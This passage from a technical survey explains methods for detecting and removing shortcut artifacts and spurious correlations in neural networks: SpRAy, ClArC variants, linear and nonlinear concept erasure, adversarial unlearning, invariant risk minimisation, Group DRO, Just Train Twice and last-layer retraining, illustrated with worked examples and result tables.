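Somebody still has to know which artifact to look for. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, produces candidates by grouping explanations of single predictions:

1. For every image in a class, calculate a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer according to their contributions. The pixel scores add up to the output.
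2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and split the resulting network of links into clusters.
3. Have a person look at images from each cluster and decide whether the classifier is relying on something legitimate.

In one popular collection, the heatmaps of horse pictures formed four clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster and on hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two it relied on a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also revealed that a second classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

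Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, by ranking the classes by a score for how clearly their clusters separate. Among the 20 highest-ranked classes, the score was a good guide to which contained artifacts, but a low score didn't rule out an artifact. A distinct cluster can also be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third revealed an artifact, bare male torsos.

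### One formula for adding and removing

Let x be the activations of an image, v the artifact's direction and z a reference point. Both versions of ClArC use

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is, and vvᵀx is the part of x that lies along v. The formula replaces that part with the corresponding part of z and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

In the augmentative version (A-ClArC), z is the average of the artifact examples. The developer continues training while applying h at random to images of all classes, without changing their labels. This is the same idea as pasting frames onto photographs in TDA. Only the layers after the edit are trained. Delzer and Bender point out that if the earlier layers changed too, the artifact's direction could move away from v.

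In the projective version (P-ClArC), z is the average of the clean examples. The developer applies h to every image the deployed model receives, and does not need to retrain it.

Consider a layer with two activations, the first for frames and the second for how irregular the lesion is. The network adds them up and answers "malignant" if the score is above 3. The frame direction is v = (1, 0), and the average clean image is at z = (0, 2). The projective version then has these effects:

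| Image | Activations before | Score | Activations after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mole with a frame | (4, 1) | 5, wrong | (0, 1) | 1, right |
| Malignant mole without a frame | (0, 4) | 4, right | (0, 4) | 4, right |

For the augmentative version, suppose the average framed image is at (4, 2). The method moves an unframed image of a benign mole from (0, 1) to (4, 1) and keeps the label "benign". The network gives it a score of 5, so its loss is high. Further training on many such examples lowers the weight of the first activation, because that activation no longer helps predict the label.

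In this example, projection has the same effect as setting that weight to zero by hand. Unlike projection, retraining also lets the network learn to make better use of other features. Anders and colleagues therefore describe projection as suppressing the artifact rather than unlearning it, and they don't expect projection to make the model generalise better.

### The watermark argument

Anders and colleagues argue that adding an artifact is easier to model than removing one. A program can stamp an opaque watermark onto a photograph using only the watermark, but to remove it, the program would need the original pixels underneath. No formula can recover those pixels from the stamped image, because photographs that differ only in the covered area look identical once stamped.

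This argument is convincing for pixels but less so for activations. Inside the network, h overwrites the position along v in both versions, so adding the artifact also destroys information. In the example above, images at (0, 1) and (2, 1) would both end up at (4, 1). The augmentative version still has the advantage that the network trains on the edited activations and can adapt to them.

### Results of adding the artifact

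Anders and colleagues first tested small pictures of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they trained networks on data in which 20% of that digit's images had a distinctive colour. All the networks were right about 99% of the time on test images coloured in the same way. When every test image had the colour, some networks' accuracy hardly changed, but others' fell to about 10%, meaning they classified nearly every image as the coloured digit. The researchers then continued training with the colour added to 20% of the images of all digits, and every network returned to nearly its normal accuracy. They added the colour directly to the images, so this test supports inserting an artifact in general rather than editing activations.

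On ImageNet, they continued training a VGG-16 network on 100 classes, pasting one artifact at a time onto the images. A comparison network got the same extra training without the artifact. They then pasted the artifact onto every test image. Training with the artifact clearly improved accuracy for Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons and for the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, where accuracy recovered to about 50%. The gain was slight for mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. There was little or no gain for a watermark on garbage trucks, a smaller watermark on cartons, or rounded picture corners, but these artifacts had barely affected the comparison network, so there was little accuracy to recover.

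Adding the artifact to the activations seemed to work even better. The retrained network did far better than the comparison network on all four artifacts in the test, and at the best layer it was almost as accurate as on clean data. However, the researchers created the test by adding the same direction v they had used in training. If v doesn't represent the artifact, a network can pass this test and still rely on the artifact. So they also checked heatmaps, which showed that the network still used part of a coloured pattern on ocarinas.

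The best layer for unlearning an artifact depended on the artifact. The jigsaw pattern, which looks much the same in every picture, was easiest to unlearn at the input, while the mannequin heads were easiest at a late layer.

### Results of projection

Anders and colleagues tested projection on ISIC 2019, in which colourful plasters appear only next to melanocytic nevi, a kind of benign mole. A network that relies on the plasters could miss a melanoma with a plaster beside it. At the latest of three layers, adding the plaster direction to all the activations lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection returned both figures almost to their original values.

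The first result shows that the direction strongly affects the diagnosis. The recovery is less informative because the formula cancels anything added along v: h(x + cv) = h(x) for any number c. The researchers also had to measure these probabilities on the training images. For real plasters, they show heatmaps of three photographs, in which the network relied less on the plaster and more on the mole after projection.

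The results were weaker on Adience, a collection of faces, where a network trained to predict gender had learned to associate shirt collars with men. Too few women wore collars to fit the direction on both sexes, so the team used only pictures of men. Projection corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men but made 0.4% of its correct answers wrong. For women, it corrected 3.1% of the errors and made 0.9% of the correct answers wrong. Since the network had already been right 94% of the time, overall accuracy fell.

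The shortcut mainly harms women who wear collars, but projection didn't reliably reduce the collar's influence in their pictures, and in one example the influence increased. In another picture, the direction responded to a pearl necklace. The direction also seems to have included uncovered ears, which often appear alongside collars in pictures of men.

### Useful features along the same direction

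Projection leaves clean images nearly unchanged only if they all have about the same position along v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. In the two-activation example, the assumption fails if the framed moles used to fit the direction were also more irregular, so that v is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Projection then moves the unframed malignant mole from (0, 4) to (−0.96, 3.28). Its score drops from 4 to 2.32, and the network classifies it as benign.

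This could easily happen with the annotated skin sample. Most of its framed moles are malignant, so a direction fitted on all the images would probably include signs of malignancy. Fitting it only on images with the same diagnosis avoids this, but as with the collars, the direction may not work for the other diagnosis.

Part of the problem is how developers estimate v. Suppose that one neuron responds to both frames and brightness, and another only to brightness. The best way to detect a frame is to subtract the second activation from the first, so the classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −1). But adding a frame changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). Projecting out the classifier's direction would change the frame's effect on the activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), leaving much of it in place but spread over both neurons.

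Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore recommend a direction based on the correlation between activations and artifact labels. For an artifact that is either present or absent, this amounts to the direction from the average clean example to the average artifact example. When they inserted artifacts into images, VGG-16's activations moved in a direction over 90% similar to this one, compared with less than 60% for directions from classifiers. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also favours correlation-based directions. A classifier's accuracy does not reveal the problem, since *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers used to fit CAVs are often highly accurate while relying on spurious correlations of their own.

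Even a careful estimate of an artifact's direction can overlap with useful features. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) fitted a direction for light reflections using pairs of skin photographs that differed only in a pasted reflection. Clean photographs with pale skin or white patches still scored high along it, and these features may matter for the diagnosis. Suppressing more artifacts also does more damage. When the team suppressed ten at once in computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of bird, one network's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.3% to 3.6%.

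One remedy is to separate the directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) note in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that features that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, get similar CAVs. They fit many CAVs at once, penalizing pairs that are not at right angles, and report that removing a shortcut then does less harm to related features. If the penalty is too strong, though, the directions no longer match the features.

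### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues instead apply projection only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a class that the artifact is known to favour, or when a separate detector finds the artifact in the image. In their example, a horse classifier relies on striped hurdles. Suppressing stripes makes sense when the network predicts "horse", but it would be harmful for a zebra.

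The table gives accuracy in percent on ISIC 2019. The clean images had none of three known artifacts (plasters, skin markings and reflections), and the other test set had a reflection pasted onto every image.

| Network | Test images | No correction | Always corrected | If the class matches | If the class matches and the detector responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
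| ResNet18 | Reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16 | Reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet | Reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |

Correcting every image lowered scores on clean photographs by 16 to 34 points. Correcting only when both conditions were met kept the loss below one point, but ResNet18 also gained less than one point on images with reflections. The detectors sometimes missed the artifact, which left the shortcut in place. Checking only the predicted class worked better on images with reflections. When the correction is applied, it can still distort useful features in that image.

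### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Dreyer and colleagues developed a third version, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which neither adds nor removes anything. It retrains the later layers with an extra penalty for each image:

penalty = (∇f(x) · v)².

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how quickly the network's output changes with each activation, and its product with v gives the rate of change along the artifact's direction. In the two-activation example with v = (1, 0), a network that weights both activations equally has a penalty of 1. If the weight of the frame activation is zero, the penalty is also zero. The method thus trains directly for invariance, but only to small steps along v, so a network could in principle still respond to a large one.

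The developer can restrict RR-ClArC's penalty to one class. Dreyer and colleagues put timestamps on ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC made the network worse at recognising classes related to the timestamps, such as digital clocks. RR-ClArC, applied only to the tench output, did not have this effect.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then on images with the artifact. For ISIC, the team added a nearly invisible pattern to images of one class. For CelebA, they used an existing link between collars and non-blond hair.

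| Data and network | Ordinary training | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC, EfficientNet | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
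| CelebA, EfficientNet | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in every row. However, it lowered EfficientNet's accuracy on clean images by about 5 points on both datasets, although Dreyer and colleagues write that it does not significantly hurt accuracy on such images. RR-ClArC also lengthened VGG-16's training time by about 20%. P-ClArC was unpredictable, doing almost no harm in some rows and ruining the network in others, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also found severe losses on clean images.

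### Word embeddings that still contained the bias

Language researchers had used projection before ClArC. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from all words that are not gendered by definition, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

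Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and sorted them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the former leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. The classifier reached 96.5% on a second method, which trains embeddings to concentrate gender in one number and then drops that number.

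This happens because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program that screens job applications could learn from such words to favour men, without using any explicitly gendered ones.

### Linear concept erasure

Later methods are stricter and aim to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. An early one trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier succeeds. *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds of this method removed 360 dimensions from a language model's representation but still left some information about parts of speech.

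The same paper proves that a simple condition is enough. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. When the attribute was part of speech, this removed only 17 dimensions.

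By the same condition, P-ClArC removes all linear information when v points along the line between the two averages, because projection then makes them equal. Projection generally doesn't make them equal when v comes from a classifier.

Two groups of images can have the same average activation and still differ. Suppose an activation is 0 for every image without a frame, and −2 or +2, equally often, for images with one. Both averages are 0, so no linear classifier can separate the two groups. But a rule that checks whether the activation is far from 0 can, and the later layers of a neural network can learn such a rule.

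A linear classifier trained for another task can also remain biased after erasure. The LEACE researchers erased gender from representations of short biographies, then used them to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

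A likely reason, noted in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), is that the guarantee holds over everyone together but not within each class of the task. For example, an activation could be higher for women among nurses but higher for men among surgeons. The overall averages would then match, yet a classifier for nurses could still favour women.

Linear erasure works well when the next step is simple. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about language from representations of Swiss court summaries. This improved search for the same case in another language, which only requires comparing representations, in every test except one where the score was already perfect. Linear erasure can also remove useful information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a variant that keeps the linear guarantee while preserving the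 relationship between the representation and the task's labels.

The LEACE researchers suspected that hiding an attribute from every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation is generally infeasible, but recent methods have come closer than that suggests. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of non-linear classifier recovered gender from edited biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting professions was between 73% and 75%. On another dataset, however, one classifier beat the equivalent guess by about 7 points. A classifier's failure to recover an attribute is also weak evidence that the attribute was erased. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found a case in which earlier classifiers had failed mainly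 because they were hard to train, while the information was still in the representation.

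## Training objectives that discourage use of the bias

Concept erasure edits a representation that a network has already learned. Developers can also intervene during training by changing the loss so that relying on the artifact does less to reduce it. The images stay unchanged. Some of these methods need an artifact label for every training image, some need labels only for a small validation set, and others need none.

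### Adversarial unlearning

Adversarial unlearning gives the network a second task. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. One small classifier, called a head, uses the list to predict the diagnosis, and a second head uses it to predict whether the image has a frame. Every training image therefore needs a frame label. The frame head minimises its own loss, while the feature extractor minimises

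diagnosis loss − λ · frame loss.

Because of the minus sign, the extractor's loss falls when the frame head does badly. The number λ sets how much this matters.

Each update trains the frame head to recognise frames better. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the frame head's gradient by −λ before it reaches the extractor. If raising an activation would help the frame head, the reversed gradient lowers it. The gradient from the diagnosis head is not reversed, so the extractor keeps features that help with the diagnosis unless they also reveal the frame.

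Some versions replace the reversal with a confusion loss, which is lowest when the frame head gives "frame" and "no frame" equal probability:

confusion loss = −½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.9 this is 1.20, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.69. An even split is a sensible target because a head that is always confidently wrong still has the information. Either way, the method can fail if the head is too weak to detect the remaining information, just as weak classifiers can make concept erasure look complete.

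### Unlearning skin tone

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) used these techniques in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* to make a lesion classifier less dependent on skin tone. They started with 4,316 photographs of tumours that people had labelled by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They trained on types 1 and 2 and tested on the rest. The figures are AUCs in percent.

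| Training | Types 3 and 4 | Types 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Gradient reversal | 87.3 | 83.4 |
| Confusion loss and gradient reversal | 88.3 | 85.3 |

The combined method narrowed the gap between the two groups from 3.7 to 3.0 points. It isn't obvious why, since the training images included only the two lightest types, and the second head could therefore teach the extractor to ignore only the difference between those two.

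A second experiment used 35,574 ISIC photographs for training, which have no skin-tone labels. A program estimated skin type from the lightest of eight small patches near the edges of each picture. On the labelled photographs, its estimate was within one point of the human label only 61% of the time. The test sets were three outside collections, some of which contain both dermoscopic images and ordinary clinical photographs.

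| Training | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | Asan, clinical | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.9 | 61.6 | 76.8 | 85.3 | 74.4 |
| Gradient reversal | 80.3 | 60.8 | 76.5 | 85.8 | 78.7 |
| Confusion loss | 82.5 | 70.7 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| Both | 82.0 | 64.1 | 74.0 | 91.8 | 77.1 |

The confusion loss improved all five results. The gain on Asan is the most relevant, because its patients are mostly South Korean while those in ISIC are mostly white. But the combined method, which had done best in the first experiment, lowered the score on Asan. The two MClass sets contain only 20 melanomas each, so small differences there mean little.

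Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspect that their program mistook dark lighting for dark skin, so the network may have become less sensitive to lighting rather than to skin tone. That could explain why the confusion loss helped most on clinical photographs. They recommend further analysis to confirm the cause. The trap sets described earlier tested unlearning more directly, and on those sets it improved ResNet18's score by less than 7 points.

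### When the artifact and the diagnosis are correlated

Removing all information about an artifact is the wrong goal if the artifact correlates with the label in the training data. A perfect classifier that used only the lesion would call 83% of the framed moles in the annotated skin sample malignant but only 44% of the unframed ones, because those are the true proportions. Its answers would therefore correlate with frames even though it never used them.

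Full unlearning penalises this classifier. If the representation contained no information about frames, the classifier would have to answer "malignant" at the same rate with and without a frame. Achieving that with the fewest errors would mean calling about 247 framed malignant moles benign, which is 6% of the whole sample.

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing*, prove the general point for a linear model. Let s be the real signal, such as the lesion's appearance. Suppose that

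label = c · s and artifact = a · s + independent noise.

The best classifier outputs c · s, where s is the signal, and the covariance of this output with the artifact is a · c · Var(s). This is zero only if the data are unbiased (a = 0) or there is nothing to learn. A penalty on the covariance therefore pushes the network to rely less on the signal. Among examples with the same label, however, c · s is constant, so the covariance is zero.

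They recommend penalising only the dependence that remains within each class:

diagnosis loss + λ · dependence(representation, artifact | label).

A perfect classifier meets this condition because it classifies every malignant mole as malignant, whether or not the image has a frame. At each update, the developer estimates the dependence from the current batch of images, and the gradient step reduces it.

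Reimers and colleagues tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, varying how fur colour was related to species. In the first row below, all the dogs had light fur and all the cats had dark fur. The figures are percent accuracy on an unbiased test set, averaged over three runs. Both penalties use the same measure of dependence.

| Dogs with dark fur (and cats with light fur) | Ordinary training | Full independence | Independence within each class |
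|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 40% | 85.9 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The conditional penalty beat the unconditional one at every level of bias, by up to 4 points. But it never beat ordinary training by as much as 2 points, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the training data contained no dark dogs or light cats.

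### Counterfactual invariance

Whether to compare all examples or only those with the same label depends on how the data came about. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work this out from a formal definition. Let Z be a factor that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and nothing else had changed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

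f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Real data contains only one version of each input, and the counterfactual version is hard to produce for text. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a pattern that every counterfactually invariant model must show in ordinary data.

In the first case, the label causes the input. A reviewer's opinion of a film determines both the star rating and the words of the review. The genre also affects the words, and it may be correlated with the rating, for instance because fans of romantic comedies rate generously. The part of the text that genre doesn't affect is connected to genre only through the rating. So if a model uses only that part, its output must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

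In the second case, the input causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it is helpful. Suppose book reviewers are more upbeat than other reviewers, and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily than other shoppers. Sentiment then correlates with votes, although it doesn't cause them. The model's output must be independent of sentiment across all reviews. Comparing only reviews with equal votes would create a false link between writing quality and sentiment, because a badly written review that still got many votes is probably about a book, and therefore probably upbeat.

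Comparing within labels is also right in the second case if the correlation is purely spurious and arose from how people selected the data. For moles diagnosed by biopsy, the disease causes the appearance, so the theory agrees with Reimers and colleagues.

Training adds one of two penalties to the loss. Both use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

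- marginal penalty = MMD(outputs with Z = 0, outputs with Z = 1)
- conditional penalty = the same distance within each label, added up over the labels

Each training example needs a value for Z or a stand-in for it. For every batch, the program groups the model's outputs by Z, measures the distance between the groups' distributions, and updates the model to reduce it.

To test this, Veitch and colleagues altered common words in Amazon clothing reviews, for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx", so that the spelling correlated with the rating. They then switched the spelling in the test reviews. As few as 1.4% of predictions changed with the conditional penalty, which fits this case, compared with at least 2.8% with the marginal penalty. In a test with real sentiment words, where the label was again a cause of the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives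 than it was with no penalty. On MultiNLI, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, while the marginal penalty did not help.

Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because it compares distributions of scores rather than scores for individual inputs. If a frame raised the scores of some benign moles and lowered those of others, the two distributions could still match. A penalty that is too strong makes the model give the same answer to every input.

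### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses information about each example's source rather than artifact labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues call each source an environment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, but a cow's shape identifies it in both. IRM aims to learn a representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

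The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number w, which stays at 1, and measures whether changing w would reduce the loss in any environment. Training minimises the sum over environments of

loss + λ · (slope of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1)².

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A model that used only colour would settle on 85% confidence, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The method penalises any slope in the loss as the model's output is scaled up, and here the slopes would be about 0.087 and −0.087. A model that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in both environments, so 75%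 confidence would suit both and the slopes would be zero.

The average loss is 0.42 for the colour model and 0.56 for the shape model, so ordinary training favours colour. Once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 19, the penalty outweighs this difference, and updates shift the model's reliance from colour to shape. The researchers reversed the link between colour and label in the test images. On these images, ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy and IRM reached 66.9%. A model that ignored colour could reach at most 75%.

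These results are hard to reproduce in other settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the experiment used a λ of about 91,000, chosen from 50 random combinations of settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs simple environments in which the simplified form of IRM on which this penalty is based does worse than ordinary training. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on a different set of coloured digits and found no improvement over ordinary training with either of two ways of defining the environments.

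The environments also have to differ in how the bias relates to the label. Two random halves of one skin collection would have the same link between frames and malignancy, so the penalty would not reveal that the link is unstable. A developer would need images from clinics whose framing habits differ.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Where every training image has both a diagnosis and an artifact label, a developer can train directly for the worst group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the highest of the group losses:

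minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each update it multiplies each weight by e^(η · loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then trains on each image in proportion to its group's weight. The table shows one such step for the skin sample, with invented losses and a large step size, η = 1.

| Group | Average loss | Weight before | Weight after |
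|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no frame | 0.1 | 25% | 9.8% |
| Benign, frame | 2.0 | 25% | 65.7% |
| Malignant, frame | 0.1 | 25% | 9.8% |
| Malignant, no frame | 0.5 | 25% | 14.7% |

The 104 framed benign moles now dominate training. When their loss falls, the weight shifts to other groups, whereas reweighting by group size keeps the weights fixed.

The method can fail when a large network memorises the training set, because the loss is then near zero in every group and there is almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed that a strong penalty on large weights or ending training early fixes this by preventing the network from fitting its training data perfectly. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

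| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The same restrictions made ordinary training worse. A network that can't fit all the data has to make errors on some of it, and the average loss is lowest when those errors fall on the smallest groups.

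Small groups are still a problem because a network can fit them in training and then fail on new members. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. In the skin sample, the added term is about four times as large for framed benign moles as for unframed ones. On Waterbirds, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

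### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training image by group is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of that work by using a first network's mistakes as a guide. Their method (JTT) trains an ordinary network briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set. It then trains a second network on

(sum of losses outside the error set) + λ · (sum of losses inside it).

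If λ is 50, each image that the first network misclassified counts 50 times in the second network's updates. A first network that relies on frames would misclassify many framed benign moles, so these images would get more weight without anyone having labelled the frames.

In Waterbirds, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%). The error set contained 87.5% of these images, and they made up 19% of the set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

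Training of the first network has to stop at the right time, because a network trained for too long memorises the exceptions and leaves the error set empty, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and λ using a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, just 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set, but half that number did not.

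### Retraining the last layer

All the methods so far train most or all of the network to avoid the artifact, which may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

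Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts with an ordinary network, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally large. With h(x) for the activations that feed into the last layer, the new weights w minimise

average loss of w · h(x) on the balanced data + λ · Σ|wⱼ|.

Each update changes only w. In the earlier example with one activation for frames and one for irregular lesions, framed moles in the balanced data are benign as often as malignant. The updates therefore shrink the weight on the frame activation, and the second term tends to push it all the way to zero.

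Only the balanced data need group labels, and fitting the layer takes minutes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

DFR can't recover a feature that the network never learned or has already discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, a new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle. When it matched in 99% of images, the new layer did nearly as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. Fitting the new classifier on features from all layers instead improved worst-group accuracy on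 several benchmarks.

### Penalising explanations

A developer who knows where the artifact is can penalise the network for responding to that region. This requires a mask for each image, like those used for inpainting, but the image itself stays unedited. A simple objective is

diagnosis loss + λ · Σ over masked pixels (∂output/∂pixel)².

Like RR-ClArC, this method penalises sensitivity, but to pixels rather than to a direction in the activations. Suppose the output is a · frame + b · lesion, and the frame and the lesion predict the diagnosis equally well. The penalty is then λa², so each update reduces a, and the diagnosis loss makes b grow to compensate. Other versions calculate the explanation differently. Reimers and colleagues mention one that uses contextual decomposition to direct a network towards the useful areas of an image.

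The penalty only works on artifacts with a definite location, so it can't handle lighting or compression. Like RR-ClArC, it also restricts only the model's response to small changes, so the output could still differ between a framed and an unframed image.

### Why some examples must contradict the artifact

Suppose that every malignant mole in a dataset has a frame and no benign one does. A model that uses the lesion and one that uses the frame can then give identical answers on every image. The labels alone can't show which is right, and the methods fail in corresponding ways:

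| Method | What happens without contradicting examples |
|---|---|
| Full adversarial unlearning | Removing the frame information also removes the diagnosis |
| Conditional penalties | No class contains both framed and unframed images to compare |
| IRM | The frame predicts the label perfectly in every environment |
| Group DRO | Two of the four groups are empty |
| Just Train Twice | The error set contains no exceptions to the shortcut |
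| DFR | Nobody can assemble a balanced dataset |

A theorem by Veitch and colleagues has a similar requirement, called overlap, which means that each observed value of Z must occur with at least two different labels. Their proof that the best counterfactually invariant model is also the best choice for the worst case requires both overlap and a purely spurious correlation. Explanation penalties avoid this problem because the mask supplies the missing information.

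### SITAR

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) presents SITAR, a method that requires neither artifact labels nor examples that contradict the shortcut. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, and training encourages each number to represent a separate factor, such as colour. In place of the missing examples, the method relies on the assumption that the numbers most strongly correlated with the label represent shortcuts.

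For each batch, the program calculates vⱼ, the absolute correlation between number j and the label. It adds random noise in proportion:

noisy zⱼ = zⱼ + α · vⱼ · random noise.

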